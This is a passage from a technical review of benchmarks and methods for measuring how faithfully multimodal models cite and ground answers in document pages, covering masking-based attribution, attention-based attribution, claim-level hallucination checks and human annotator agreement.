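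These percentages measure support for the model's answer, right or wrong. GPT-4o answered 43.4% of the English questions correctly, so nearly half of its answers must have been wrong but had page citations that the judge accepted. Some may be accurate readings of the wrong page, such as last year's accounts. The judge may also have accepted too many citations. Its prompt contained the answer and the pages but not the question, so a figure for the wrong year would pass if it appeared on the page.

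#### Irrelevant pages and wrong citations

*AttriSwarm* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on retrieval and citation, using CiteVQA questions with retrieved pages. When the number of pages increased from ten to twenty, GPT-5.1's accuracy rose slightly, from 53.1% to 54.7%, but its score for citing the right pages, which combines precision and recall, fell from 50.7 to 45.6.

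CiteVQA also tested 245 questions with all the evidence pages kept in the input and between 2 and 32 irrelevant pages added. Across three small Qwen models, accuracy was 14.6 points lower with 32 extra pages than with 2, and a larger share of the cited pages were irrelevant. Some of that increase is expected, since even a model that cited pages at random would cite more irrelevant ones as their number grew, but this doesn't explain the drop in accuracy.

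Their own system, AttriSwarm, has one copy of the model examine each page separately and mark any evidence on it, while another copy combines the results. With training for these roles, it lost only 1.9 points over the same range. That comparison doesn't separate the effect of training from the effect of examining pages separately, but a test using GPT-5.1 without this training does. It answered 66.3% of the questions correctly, 11.6 points more than the same model reading twenty pages together. Its page citations improved to 58.2, but its boxes overlapped the evidence by only 16% on average.

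## Finding the evidence an answer depends on: DocAttriBench and MultAttnAttrib

A model can cite a source it never used, so researchers usually test what an answer depends on by changing the source and checking whether the answer changes. According to Wallat and colleagues, if a citation is faithful, altering the relevant information in the source should change the statement or make the model rely on other evidence or its memory. Adding an irrelevant document should not change the citation.

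A small edit to a source can change which passage a model cites. In one of Khan and Bhuyan's tests, a model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited a passage about Ledger. After they copied four words of that answer into the plot summary of a Batman television episode, the model gave the same answer but cited the summary.

Such tests need a control without the planted words. In one variant, Khan and Bhuyan planted the words in a passage that the answer already cited for a different sentence. The model cited that passage in 79% to 90% of cases with the planted words and in every case without them, so the high rate does not show that the planted words attracted the citations.

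### Hiding one region at a time

*DocAttriBench* (De Grandis, Cappelletti et al., 2026) applies the same idea to page images. Its method, MAPPET, hides parts of a page and measures how much less probable the answer becomes.

1. Layout software divides the page into elements, such as paragraphs, tables and pictures.
2. Qwen2.5-VL-7B receives the page, the question and a known answer, and the researchers record the probability it gives each token of that answer.
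3. They hide one element, record the probabilities again, and repeat this for every element.
4. They attribute the answer to the element whose absence lowers the probabilities most.

CiteVQA's construction also masked elements, but there the test was whether a model could still answer. MAPPET uses perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about a piece of text. For an answer of N tokens,

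perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σᵢ log P(tᵢ))

where P(tᵢ) is the probability of the i-th token given the page, the question and the earlier tokens. A perplexity of 1 means the model is certain of every token. A perplexity of 4 means it is as unsure as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. The score of a region is

score = log(perplexity with the region hidden) − log(perplexity with the full page)

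Suppose the answer is "12%", which the model splits into two tokens, and the page has a table, a paragraph and a photograph. The probabilities below are invented.

| Hidden region | P("12") | P("%") | Perplexity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.11 | |
| Table | 0.10 | 0.90 | 3.33 | 1.10 |
| Paragraph | 0.72 | 0.90 | 1.24 | 0.11 |
| Photograph | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.11 | 0.00 |

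With the table hidden, perplexity is 1/√(0.10 × 0.90) = 3.33, and the table's score is log(3.33) − log(1.11) = 1.10. MAPPET attributes the answer to the table and keeps an example only if the top score is at least 0.1 and exceeds the next one by at least 0.1. This example easily meets both conditions.

De Grandis and colleagues built DocAttriBench by running MAPPET on eight existing collections of questions and keeping only questions tied to a single page. The benchmark has 295,554 questions with evidence boxes on 237,418 images of pages, slides and websites. Only 964 of the 10,535 test questions come from the long-document benchmarks LongDocURL and MMLongBench-Doc, and the model receives just one page even for these.

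Much of MAPPET's accuracy comes from its filter. Three annotators marked the evidence in samples of 100 examples. On pages from MMLongBench-Doc, the region chosen with a larger model, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, matched an annotator's box in 61.7% of cases before filtering and 89.1% after. MAPPET is therefore better suited to building a dataset, which can leave out doubtful cases, than to explaining every answer a user gets.

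The researchers also found that the chosen regions were, on average, both needed and sufficient for InternVL2.5-8B, which had played no part in choosing them. Hiding the chosen region roughly halved the typical probability of an answer token, while hiding a random region of the same size lowered it by about 16%. Hiding everything except the chosen region made the answer slightly more probable than it was with the full page.

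However, the threshold of 0.1 is low. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, hiding a random region produced an average drop equivalent to a score of 0.23, perhaps partly because some random regions overlapped the evidence. A score just above 0.1 is a weak sign that a region matters, so the comparison with the other regions is important.

### Accurate answers with badly placed boxes

De Grandis and colleagues then asked models to answer the test questions and draw a box around the evidence. As in CiteVQA, boxes had to meet an IoU threshold of 0.5. The researchers also fine-tuned three of the models on DocAttriBench's training examples. The table gives averages over the seven test collections, in percent.

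| Model | Text accuracy, original | Text accuracy, fine-tuned | Box F1, original | Box F1, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 58.2 | 61.5 | 9.5 | 59.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 59.6 | 58.5 | 14.9 | 65.6 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 59.2 | 56.1 | 8.9 | 63.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 64.0 | not tested | 40.4 | not tested |

Among the general-purpose models, which had no special training in marking evidence, Qwen3-VL-32B was by far the best at placing boxes, but its box score was still 24 points below its text accuracy. Fine-tuning raised the smaller models' box scores by about 50 points but did not consistently improve their answers. On pages from MMLongBench-Doc, InternVL's box score rose from 2.1% to 66.5% while its text accuracy fell from 58.5% to 47.3%. Some of the gain in box scores may come from the models learning where the layout software draws its boxes, since the same software supplied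 the regions for training and testing.

As with CiteVQA, a correct box doesn't show that the model used that region to answer. When the researchers supplied the answer and asked only for the box, the fine-tuned InternVL scored 68.1%, slightly higher than when it also had to write the answer.

The reference boxes have a similar limitation, because MAPPET chose them by masking regions and measuring how Qwen2.5-VL-7B's output changed. If another model draws a matching box, its own answer may not have depended on that region. To check, researchers would have to run the masking test on that model with the answer it gave.

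### Repeated evidence and misleading evidence

Masking one region at a time fails when the evidence appears twice. Suppose the paragraph in the example also gives the 12% figure. With the table hidden, the model can still read the figure in the paragraph, so the probability of "12" might fall only from 0.90 to 0.85. The table's score would then be 0.03 instead of 1.10, and the paragraph's score would be low for the same reason. MAPPET would then discard the example, which is reasonable for a dataset. But annual reports often repeat their main figures, and a user would still want to know where the answer came from.

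*Cited but Unused* (2026) measured this weakness on text by testing how well removing one passage at a time traces the origin of claims. The method's AUROC was only 0.541 to 0.667 across six models. AUROC measures how well a score separates two groups, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. According to the paper, a model can still produce the same value from the remaining passages or from memory, regardless of which source it originally used.

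If two passages each contain the full answer, removing either one changes nothing, so masking one passage at a time scores both at 0. Removing sources in combinations should help. *ContextCite* (2024) removes random subsets of the sources and fits a linear model that gives each source a weight. In one example, 32 such removals were enough for a context of 98 sentences. The Shapley value averages what a source adds to different subsets of the others. If the two duplicate passages are added in random order, whichever comes first supplies the answer, so each gets a Shapley value of 1/2. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026) found removing single sources reasonable when computing power is limited, but less accurate and robust than using Shapley values.

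Removing combinations of sources doesn't solve the problem of memory, because a model that already knows the answer can give it no matter which sources are missing. *Cited but Unused* reports a ContextCite result for only one model, on which the method scored 0.507, no better than chance.

A region can also influence a model's answer without supporting it. If a question asks about this year and the model takes 21% from last year's table, hiding that table will make "21%" much less probable. The table's high masking score correctly identifies the source of the answer, but the answer is wrong. A masking score therefore needs a separate check that the region supports the answer to the question asked.

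The number of model runs is another obstacle for long documents. Explaining one answer about a 100-page report with ten regions on each page would take 1,001 runs, counting the run with nothing hidden. With only five retrieved pages, it would take 51.

### Reading evidence from the model's attention

*MULTATTNATTRIB* (2026), from the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Adobe Research, avoids these repeated runs by using the model's attention weights. A model computes these weights in separate units called heads. Qwen3-VL-30B, the model in the experiments, has 1,536 heads, and only a few respond strongly to evidence. The method doesn't require training the model, but it needs 90 labelled examples to choose the heads and set two thresholds.

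1. For each labelled example, run the model once with the real evidence and once with text or images of the same size from another document in its place.
2. Measure how much each head's attention to that position falls after the swap. Keep the heads with the largest falls, giving less credit to heads that spread their attention evenly.
3. Choose one threshold for text and one for images, so that the citations best match the labels.
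4. For a new case, run the model once over the document, question and answer. Average the selected heads' attention over each image and each short stretch of text, and cite whatever exceeds its threshold. If nothing does, cite the highest-scoring item.

The researchers tested the method on 608 questions from a set they built from 20 documents. A model wrote the questions and answers from selected text, images or both. For the baselines, the researchers prompted Qwen3-VL-30B or GPT-5.4 to identify the source of each answer. Some baselines used a retriever, which supplied either five text passages and five images, or five whole pages. The table shows citation F1 in percent.

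| Method | Text evidence | Image evidence | Text and image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-30B, prompted, full document | 48.5 | 61.7 | 49.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B, prompted, retrieved passages and captions | 56.3 | 60.4 | 56.2 |
| MultAttnAttrib, full document | 59.6 | 77.6 | 58.2 |
| MultAttnAttrib, retrieved passages and images | 66.5 | 78.6 | 60.1 |
| MultAttnAttrib, retrieved pages | 61.4 | 63.2 | 58.1 |
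| GPT-5.4, prompted, full document | 59.6 | 73.2 | 51.1 |
| GPT-5.4, prompted, retrieved passages and captions | 88.8 | 75.9 | 66.3 |

MultAttnAttrib was clearly better at finding the evidence than prompting the same model. It also took 2.2 seconds instead of 15.7 and used about 15 GB less memory. The paper's claim that the method matches GPT-5.4 holds for images but not for text, where GPT-5.4 with retrieval was 22 points ahead.

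Retrieving passages and images improved attribution, most of all for GPT-5.4 on text, but retrieving whole pages lowered MultAttnAttrib's score on images by 14 points. The retriever searched with the answer as well as the question, so these gains apply to finding support for an existing answer, and retrieval before answering would probably help less.

The method's claim to find causes is also only partly supported. Swapping the evidence shows that the evidence affects a head's attention, but not that the attention affects the answer. A head might respond to a table that the model doesn't use in its answer. Testing this would require switching off the selected heads, or hiding the cited region, and checking whether the answer changes. The test set can't show this either, because the answers are given in advance and methods are scored on finding the passage from which another model wrote them.

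### Scoring pages, regions, facts and answers separately

Even if a method correctly identifies the region a model used, the model may have misread it. In *DocScope*, Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) score the reading of evidence separately. Their benchmark has 1,124 questions about 273 documents that average 51 pages. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the questions, and 13 people marked the evidence and wrote the answers. A model must identify the pages with evidence, draw boxes around the relevant regions, state the facts it found there and answer the question.

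If a model finds page 37 and boxes the right table but writes that energy use fell by 21% instead of the table's 12%, it gets credit for the page and the region but not for the fact or the answer. The region and fact scores cover only the gold pages that the model found, so a missed page does not lower them.

| Model | Pages (F1) | Regions (strict F1) | Facts | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 87.6 | 39.7 | 68.7 | 78.9 |
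| Claude Opus 4.7 | 86.0 | 42.9 | 77.4 | 76.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 84.0 | 44.5 | 72.1 | 70.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 78.4 | 57.4 | 59.4 | 62.7 |

A benchmark that scored only the marked regions would rank GPT-5.4 first among these models, even though it was the worst at stating the facts in those regions.

GPT-5.4 also had the highest share of correct answers with a complete chain of evidence, at 29%. Another 52% of its correct answers had a partly reliable chain, and 19% had a completely unreliable one. The standard is demanding because a question has about four evidence regions on average, and missing one can break the chain. Evidence that the annotators overlooked is probably a minor factor. When reviewers examined 150 cases of models using pages outside the marked evidence, most of the pages were merely related to the question, while 11% were valid duplicates and 3% held necessary evidence that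 the annotators had missed.

Even a complete chain doesn't show where the answer came from, because the model could have assembled it afterwards.

To find out which step limits accuracy, Feng and colleagues gave four models the gold pages, then the gold regions as well, and finally the annotated facts. The gold pages raised accuracy by 4.1 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 11.6 for Qwen3-VL-235B, roughly the gain to expect from perfect retrieval. Adding the regions helped little. The facts raised accuracy most for every model, taking Sonnet to 92.0%. Like the table transcriptions in VELD-QA, the facts also identify the values needed to answer the question, so the gain can't be attributed only to correcting misreadings.

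## Checking long answers claim by claim: MM-RAGChecker and VinQA

Most answers in the experiments so far were a number, a name or a phrase, which a judge can mark as a whole. Explaining why a company's energy use fell takes several sentences, and a model may get some of them right and invent others. If a judge gives the whole answer 4 out of 5, the lost point could be for a made-up figure or a missing detail, and only the made-up figure is a hallucination.

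Scores for whole answers also tend to miss small errors. *Trust Before Fusion* (2026), a study of retrieval from sources with planted falsehoods, warns that an answer can score well for matching the general topic even when it gets a year, place or role wrong. To catch such errors, researchers split the answer into separate claims and check each one, a method first used for text. *Seeing Through the MiRAGE* (2025) adapts an early text version, the faithfulness score from the 2024 toolkit RAGAS, to images, audio and video.

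### From an answer to a set of labelled claims

*MRAG-Suite* (Ji, 2025) combines eight collections of questions about charts, slides, scanned documents, research papers, photographs and web images. Its claim checker, MM-RAGChecker, is built for answers that draw on both text and images, and it works in three steps.

1. Simple rules and a language model split the answer into claims.
2. A model judge compares each claim with each retrieved item, by default up to three images and three text passages. It decides whether the item supports the claim, contradicts it or does neither.
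3. Each claim gets one label. It is supported if any item supports it, contradicted if none supports it and at least one contradicts it, and neutral otherwise.

In an invented example, someone asks how a company's energy use changed in 2024 and why. The retriever returns a table, a paragraph about the company's plants, a chart of targets, a photograph and a page on water use. The answer makes five claims.

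| Claim | Retrieved evidence | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Energy use fell by 12% in 2024 | 12% in the table | supported |
| The Leeds plant saved the most | same statement in the paragraph | supported |
| The company replaced the lighting at nine sites | six sites in the paragraph | contradicted |
| The company dates from 1987 | none, though the claim is true | neutral |
| The company aims for a further 10% cut by 2030 | same target in the chart | supported |

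Ji defines the main measures as follows.

- Faithfulness is the share of claims that are supported, here 3/5 or 60%.
- The hallucination rate is the share of claims that are neutral, here 1/5 or 20%.
- Claim recall is the share of the key claims in a reference answer that also appear in the model's answer. If the reference has four and the answer includes three of them, claim recall is 75%.
- Context precision is the share of retrieved items that support at least one claim. The table, the paragraph and the chart do, so it is 3/5 or 60%.

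This hallucination rate is narrower than its name suggests because it leaves out claims that the sources contradict. In the example, it counts the founding date, which is true but missing from the sources, but not the number of sites, which is false and which the sources contradict. If contradicted claims also counted, two of the five claims would be hallucinations and the rate would be 40%, or 1 minus faithfulness. A fact-checker who ignored the sources would find only one error among the five claims, the number of sites.

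Another weakness of the labelling rule is that one supporting item outweighs any number of contradicting ones. If the retriever had also returned an old report that mentions nine sites, the false claim would have counted as supported. *Trust Before Fusion* avoids this by checking claims against clean evidence chosen for the question rather than everything the retriever returned.

The rule also misses claims that need several items together to support them. *Benchmarking Retrieval-Augmented Multimodal Generation for Document Question Answering* (Dong, Chang and colleagues, 2025) includes a question about how many women in the third wave of a survey never listened to the radio. The answer, 1,115, combines the number of respondents (4,021), the share who were women (49.8%) and the share of women who never listened (55.7%). Each number comes from a different figure, so no single figure supports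 the answer. A checker that compares the claim with one item at a time would probably label it neutral, although it is fully grounded. *Seeing Through the MiRAGE* also checks documents one at a time when it computes the RAGAS score, because of limits on input length.

### Gold evidence, distractors, or both

Ji tested six models with gold evidence only, gold evidence mixed with similar-looking distractors, and distractors only. These tests provide some of the most direct evidence on how retrieval quality affects fabrication, because they measure unsupported claims and not just wrong answers. The table covers the four collections of document pages, slides or technical plots. The figures are six-model averages, in percent, calculated from Ji's results for each model.

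| Collection | Measure | Distractors only | Gold and distractors | Gold only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research papers | hallucination | 62.9 | 57.1 | 53.2 |
| | faithfulness | 22.5 | 27.7 | 29.3 |
| Scanned documents | hallucination | 50.1 | 28.5 | 26.5 |
| | faithfulness | 12.2 | 20.5 | 21.4 |
| Slides | hallucination | 58.4 | 36.4 | 32.4 |
| | faithfulness | 23.7 | 42.2 | 43.8 |
| Plots | hallucination | 64.0 | 68.7 | 67.1 |
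| | faithfulness | 10.7 | 11.3 | 11.5 |

Adding the gold evidence to the distractors cut the hallucination rate by about 22 points on scanned documents and slides, and by 6 points on research papers. Removing the distractors afterwards cut it by a further 2 to 4 points. Finding the right page therefore mattered more than keeping irrelevant pages out. The same was true of accuracy for the strongest models in VELD-QA.

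On scanned documents, adding the gold evidence raised faithfulness by only 8 points, less than the fall in neutral claims. Every claim is labeled supported, neutral or contradicted, so the other 13 points or so of that fall must have gone to contradicted claims. A wrong figure counts as neutral when none of the sources concerns the question, and as contradicted once the right page is included, so the model may have fabricated just as much in both cases. On slides, most of the fall went to supported claims.

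Phi-4's results show how misleading the hallucination rate can be. On scanned documents, with gold evidence only, it had the lowest hallucination rate of the six models, 13.0%, but also the lowest faithfulness, 3.9%. By Ji's definitions, the sources therefore contradicted about 83% of its claims.

The absolute scores are less reliable than the direction of change. Ji writes that gold evidence alone raised the share of supported claims for LLaVA, the main baseline, to about 90%, but the detailed results for that model never exceed 44%. In a separate set of results, the hallucination and faithfulness rates for Qwen2.5-VL-72B on photographs add up to 108%, which is impossible under the definitions. But the direction is fairly consistent. Excluding the plots, adding the gold evidence raised faithfulness in 17 of 18 combinations of model and collection. Removing the distractors then raised it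 in 12 and lowered it in 6.

Even with good retrieval, models hallucinate more when a question is ambiguous. Ji compared 200 questions that had more than one reasonable reading with 200 clear ones and found hallucination rates of 58.7% and 49.2%, respectively. The models tended either to settle on one reading or to merge evidence for several into claims that no source supported.

On plots, gold evidence greatly improved short answers but hardly changed the faithfulness of long ones. Pixtral-12B's accuracy rose from 0.8% with distractors only to 52.0% with gold evidence only, while the faithfulness of its long answers rose only from 9.8% to 11.2%. The model could evidently read many of the plots, so its longer explanations may have added many unsupported details, or the judge may have failed to recognise support when the evidence was a plot.

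### Claims drawn from images

*MAVIS* (Song, Park and Kim, 2025) measures separately how well cited texts and cited images support the claims in an answer. Its test set has 1,000 answers to questions that people posted on Reddit with a photo. The sources are web texts and images, so the results may not carry over to long reports. Four models received five retrieved items and had to cite them in their answers. GPT-4.1 then judged how well each cited item supported its sentence.

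The average support score was 75.2% when the models retrieved only text and 46.9% when they retrieved only images. When they retrieved both, the score fell to 71.9% for text and 26.8% for images. The models also cited a smaller share of the images they received, which is consistent with the text bias that Deng and colleagues found on document pages.

The same study offers a fairly simple remedy. Before answering, the model writes down the facts in each source without seeing the question or the user's photo, then answers from these notes. This raised the support score for images from 26.8% to 56.0%. Because the judge still compared the answers with the original images, the judge's difficulty with images can't fully explain the low starting score. Song and colleagues conclude that the question had led models to see what they expected. For a long report, software could write these notes once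 for each figure, before anyone asks a question.

Some other methods improved support but made answers less useful. When Song and colleagues prompted GPT-4o to find the relevant sources and extract information from them before answering, its groundedness score rose from 62.1 to 69.3, but its informativeness score fell from 44.4 to 32.7. An answer with only one supported sentence can be 100% faithful, so a faithfulness score means little without a measure of completeness such as claim recall.

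### VinQA: answers that include the evidence

To check a text answer about a chart, the user has to turn to another page. In *VinQA*, a dataset from LG AI Research presented at the CVPR conference in 2026, the answers include the cited figures and tables, each placed just before the sentences that describe it. A user who reads "energy use fell by 21%" directly under a chart that shows 12% has a good chance of noticing the error.

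The dataset, from *Beyond Text* (Jang and Kong, 2026), covers seven kinds of document, including financial reports, textbooks and research papers, and has about 42,700 training questions and 1,605 test questions. A retriever supplies the pages for each question. Some questions need evidence from several pages or documents, and some have no answer.

The researchers score the answers with M-GroSE, which extends the text-only evaluation tool GroUSE, and use a separate measure for the choice of figures and tables.

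| Measure | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Relevance | whether the answer keeps to the question |
| Completeness | whether it covers the information needed |
| Faithfulness | whether the supplied pages support it |
| Unanswerability F1 | whether the model recognises questions without an answer |
| Visual Source F1 | whether it cites the right figures and tables |

Suppose an answer should include a bar chart and a table, but the model includes the bar chart, a map and a photograph. Precision is 1/3 because one of its three choices is right, and recall is 1/2 because it found one of the two correct items. Visual Source F1 is then 2 × (1/3 × 1/2) / (1/3 + 1/2) = 0.4. Misreading an item does not change this score, and only the faithfulness score can detect such errors.

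Training on VinQA raised the average M-GroSE score of Qwen2.5-VL-7B from about 2 to about 3.3. The best scores, from commercial models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, were about 3.5 to 3.6. Because M-GroSE scores are averaged over several criteria, they can rise without any drop in fabrication. More specific evidence comes from a separate judge that rated how faithfully the text described the figures it cited. That rating rose from 3.44 to 3.85 out of 5 when the model read whole page images. The trained model was better at placing figures in the right position, for which it scored 4.77.

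Jang and Kong also compared whole pages, with boxes marking the figures and tables, against extracted text plus cropped images. The text and crops worked better on long inputs before training, but the difference almost disappeared afterwards. A developer who can train the reader may therefore not need to extract the text and crop the images first.

### Choosing evidence among hard distractors

VinQA measures how well a model chooses figures and tables for a complete answer. MMDocRAG, the benchmark by Dong and colleagues with the radio question, also scores the choice of text. It has 4,055 questions about 222 documents that average 67 pages. The model receives 15 or 20 candidate "quotes", which are paragraphs, tables or figures from the document, and must write an answer that cites the useful ones. On average, 2.7 of the quotes are gold. The rest are hard distractors, which a retriever ranked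 highly because they resemble the question or the answer, but they don't help to answer the question.

Fixing the candidates removes differences between retrievers and tests only how the reader model uses the results. GPT-4.1 was the best of 60 models, with an F1 of 70.2% for choosing quotes. A model that cited all 15 candidates would find every gold quote with a precision of about 18%, for an F1 of roughly 30%. Two groups of human annotators, each scored against the other on 500 shared questions, reached 89.7% and 91.4%. Both groups revised the same machine-written drafts, which probably made them agree more than if they had started from scratch.

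The preprint's results show that a better overall score can hide a loss of support. Dong and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B, a text-only model that read written versions of the images, on MMDocRAG's development questions. Its overall F1 rose from 59.6% to 61.5%, and a judge's rating of its citations rose from 3.13 to 3.70 out of 5. But the share of gold text quotes it cited fell from 48.6% to 7.2%. It had learned to cite figures and tables but had almost stopped citing paragraphs. Its rating for factual accuracy barely changed, from 3.29 to 3.38.

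### Citing pages in long inputs

While VinQA and MMDocRAG give the model a short selection of material, *MMLongCite* (Zhou, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tests citation in inputs of up to 128,000 tokens. Its 2,280 questions are about documents, slides, photographs and videos. Every page, image, video frame or text passage has a number for the model to cite after each statement. MMLongCite uses GPT-5.2 as the judge, and its citation measures follow those of ALCE, a 2023 benchmark for text.

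Citation recall is the share of statements that their cited pages, taken together, fully support. This handles the radio example correctly because the judge checks all three figures together. Citation precision is the share of a statement's citations that are needed to support it, which the judge tests by removing one citation at a time. If a statement needs pages 12 and 31 and the model also cites page 5, precision is 2/3. Repeated evidence is a problem here, as it is for the masking method in DocAttriBench. If the model cites two pages that give the same figure, neither counts as needed and precision is zero.

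The table shows results on questions from the two long-document benchmarks in the collection.

| Model | LongDocURL, correctness | LongDocURL, citation F1 | MMLongBench-Doc, correctness | MMLongBench-Doc, citation F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 85.8 | 87.1 | 75.9 | 79.7 |
| Seed-2.0-Lite | 77.4 | 53.9 | 65.2 | 48.5 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 77.2 | 73.7 | 66.7 | 69.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 49.1 | 25.7 | 43.1 | 31.6 |
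| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 38.4 | 4.0 | 32.0 | 7.9 |

Seed-2.0-Lite and Qwen3.5-122B were almost equally correct, but their citation scores were about 20 points apart. Step-by-step reasoning can also improve a model's answers while making its citations worse. It raised the correctness of MiMo-VL-7B-RL on these documents from 55.3% to 61.6% but lowered its citation recall from 46.0% to 33.1%. For GLM-4.6V, however, reasoning improved both.

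Citation quality fell faster than correctness as inputs grew longer in nearly all tasks. This favors retrieval, which shortens the input, although Zhou and colleagues did not test retrieved pages. They did test packing several pages into one image, as the Amazon researchers had to do for long documents. With four LongDocURL pages in each image, the correctness of Qwen2.5-VL-72B fell only from 65.0% to 61.3%, but its citation F1 fell from 56.9% to 33.7%. Part of this loss may come from difficulty matching each part of the image to its page number rather than from weaker support for the answer.

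### When the judge misreads the chart

All of these checks depend on the judge reading the evidence correctly. If a chart shows a fall of 12% and the judge reads 21%, it will reject a claim of 12% and accept a claim of 21%. The judge may also share the answering model's weaknesses, so that both misread the chart in the same way and the judge marks the error as supported.

Ho, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested this skill directly in *Format Matters* by asking 12 open models to mark scientific claims as supported or refuted, with the same data shown either as a table or as a bar or line chart. The models did worse with charts, while people did well with both. The tables were in text form, so the comparison also reflects the general difference between reading text and reading an image. Either way, a judge should get a chart's underlying numbers as text whenever they are available, though in a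 published PDF they often aren't.

Sharper images may not close the gap, because a model can hold the relevant visual information internally and still answer wrongly, as *Encoded but Not Routed* (2026) notes from earlier studies.

A judge that misreads charts also makes good and bad systems look more alike. Suppose it accepts 70% of the chart claims that are truly supported and 30% of those that are not. A system with 80% supported claims would score 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 30% = 62%, and one with 40% would score 46%, so a real difference of 40 points would shrink to 16. If the judge labelled nearly every claim about a plot neutral, the measured difference would almost vanish, which would fit the flat faithfulness scores on plots in MRAG-Suite.

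Researchers can test for this before they trust a judge's scores. *SciTrue* (2026) describes the SciClaimEval challenge, which pairs each scientific claim with the original table or figure and with a minimally altered version. A judge that gives the same verdict on both versions has missed the detail that determines whether the claim is supported.

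## How well human annotators and model judges agree

Every grounding score depends on someone's decision about what counts as evidence or as a correct answer. If two careful people would decide differently, a model can fail a test even though one of them would have accepted its response. *ViDoRe V3* (Loison, Macé and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of disagreement on a benchmark of 3,099 questions about 26,000 pages, which include bank reports, aircraft maintenance manuals and physics slides. The annotation took about 12,000 hours.

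### How people marked the evidence

The 76 annotators each had a degree and work experience in the field they covered, and 13 senior annotators checked their work. For each question, a vision-language model first removed pages that looked irrelevant. An annotator then rated each remaining page as containing the full answer, part of it or nothing useful. The annotator also drew boxes around the supporting content and wrote an answer.

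To compare two annotators, Loison and colleagues merged each annotator's boxes on a page into one zone and measured how much the two zones overlapped. The average intersection over union (IoU) was 0.50, ranging from 0.44 on physics slides to 0.62 on pharmaceutical documents. The annotators typically agreed on which content was relevant, but some drew tightly around it and others included its surroundings. In CiteVQA, Ma and colleagues cite the 0.50 average as a reason not to rely on hand-drawn boxes.

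The overlap varied widely between pairs of zones. Loison and colleagues also report F1, which for two zones is twice the shared area divided by the sum of their areas, or 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU). If every pair had had the average IoU, the average F1 would have been 0.66, but it was 0.60. Given these two averages, at least 19% of pairs must have fallen short of an IoU of 0.5, the pass mark in CiteVQA. The share would be that low only if 18% of pairs matched exactly, 63% had an IoU of exactly 0.5 and 19% did not overlap at all. Such a distribution is unlikely, so the real share is probably higher.

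### Models' boxes against people's

Loison and colleagues gave two models the same pages that the annotators saw and asked them to answer with boxes. They compared each model with every annotator separately and kept the best match, so a model had to agree with only one annotator. Qwen3-VL-30B still averaged an F1 of 0.089 and Gemini 3 Pro 0.065, compared with 0.602 between annotators.

Much of this gap arises because the models marked only about two in five of the pages that people had marked. (The paper's text gives this figure as 16% to 17%, but its table shows that those are percentages of all the pages supplied, including pages nobody marked.) If the averages include every page that a person or the model marked, with a score of zero where only one of them did, then F1 on the pages both marked was about 0.28 for Qwen and 0.20 for Gemini, still far below the human figure.

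Two tendencies also lowered Gemini's score without necessarily making its citations useless. It often gave a page number that was off by one, with coordinates that would have been right on the neighbouring page. This may be partly because the prompt numbered pages from zero. Gemini also tended to box a single table cell or line of text, while Qwen drew larger boxes, closer to the annotators'. Someone checking a number might well prefer the box around the cell, but it overlaps very little with a box around the whole table.

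Both models did better where the evidence was clearer. On pages where the annotators' zones overlapped by at least 0.7, F1 rose to 0.311 for Qwen and 0.208 for Gemini. Ambiguous evidence therefore explains some, but not most, of the models' poor performance.

The prompt's instructions probably matter too. In CiteVQA, the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro matched 66% of the crucial elements at an IoU of 0.5 or more. The prompt numbered pages from one and specified that citations should cover complete paragraphs, tables or figures, which made the expected box size clear.

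### What a pass mark of 0.5 requires

When one box lies inside another, their IoU is the smaller area divided by the larger. Suppose a table measures 800 by 400 units. One annotator boxes all of it, and another boxes only the heading row and the row with the answer, an area of 800 by 100. Both have marked good evidence, but the IoU is 80,000 / 320,000 = 0.25, so each would fail a 0.5 threshold if the other's box were the reference. To pass, the inner box must cover at least half of the outer one.

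CiteVQA largely avoids this problem because its reference boxes follow a parser's elements, and Ma and colleagues report that parsing the same document twice gives nearly identical boundaries. The human IoU of 0.50 therefore doesn't apply to CiteVQA or make its pass mark unreasonable. Repeatable boundaries make the labels consistent, but a model that boxes only the correct two rows of a table still fails on recall, even though its evidence is good. It can then pass only if the judge rates the citation as relevant enough.

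Without a human score under the same rules, readers can rank the models but can't tell how far 66% is from what a careful person would achieve, or how much of the shortfall is due to the models. The expert audit of CiteVQA doesn't provide that score, because the experts rated evidence that the pipeline had already chosen, which is easier than finding it and drawing the boxes.

Annotators can agree much more closely under stricter rules. According to Ma and colleagues, SciEGQA required its annotators' boxes to overlap by more than 0.9 and settled the remaining disagreements by adjudication. Ma and colleagues consider this too expensive for a large benchmark.

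*Emerging Region Retrieval from Next-Token-Prediction* (2026) describes a less laborious approach that keeps the ViDoRe V3 questions but replaces the free-form boxes. A parser divided the pages into 200,682 regions, and any region that touched a human box became a candidate. A model scored each candidate's relevance from 0 to 5, and people verified the final yes-or-no labels. Because the parser sets the region boundaries, people no longer disagree about where a box should end. The labels still depend on the original annotators, because a region that none of their boxes touched cannot count as evidence.

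Ma and colleagues also tested their automatic labels indirectly, by training on them. On a test set with human boxes, a copy of Qwen3-VL-8B trained on 3,000 examples from the CiteVQA pipeline scored 78.8 on a lenient F1 measure of location. Another copy, trained on 5,000 human-labeled examples from the same PDFs, scored 81.0. The automatic labels thus worked almost as well, with fewer examples. But in both training sets, the researchers kept only examples on which Gemini 3 Pro's boxes matched the labels closely enough, which would have removed many of the bad labels.

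### Agreement beyond chance

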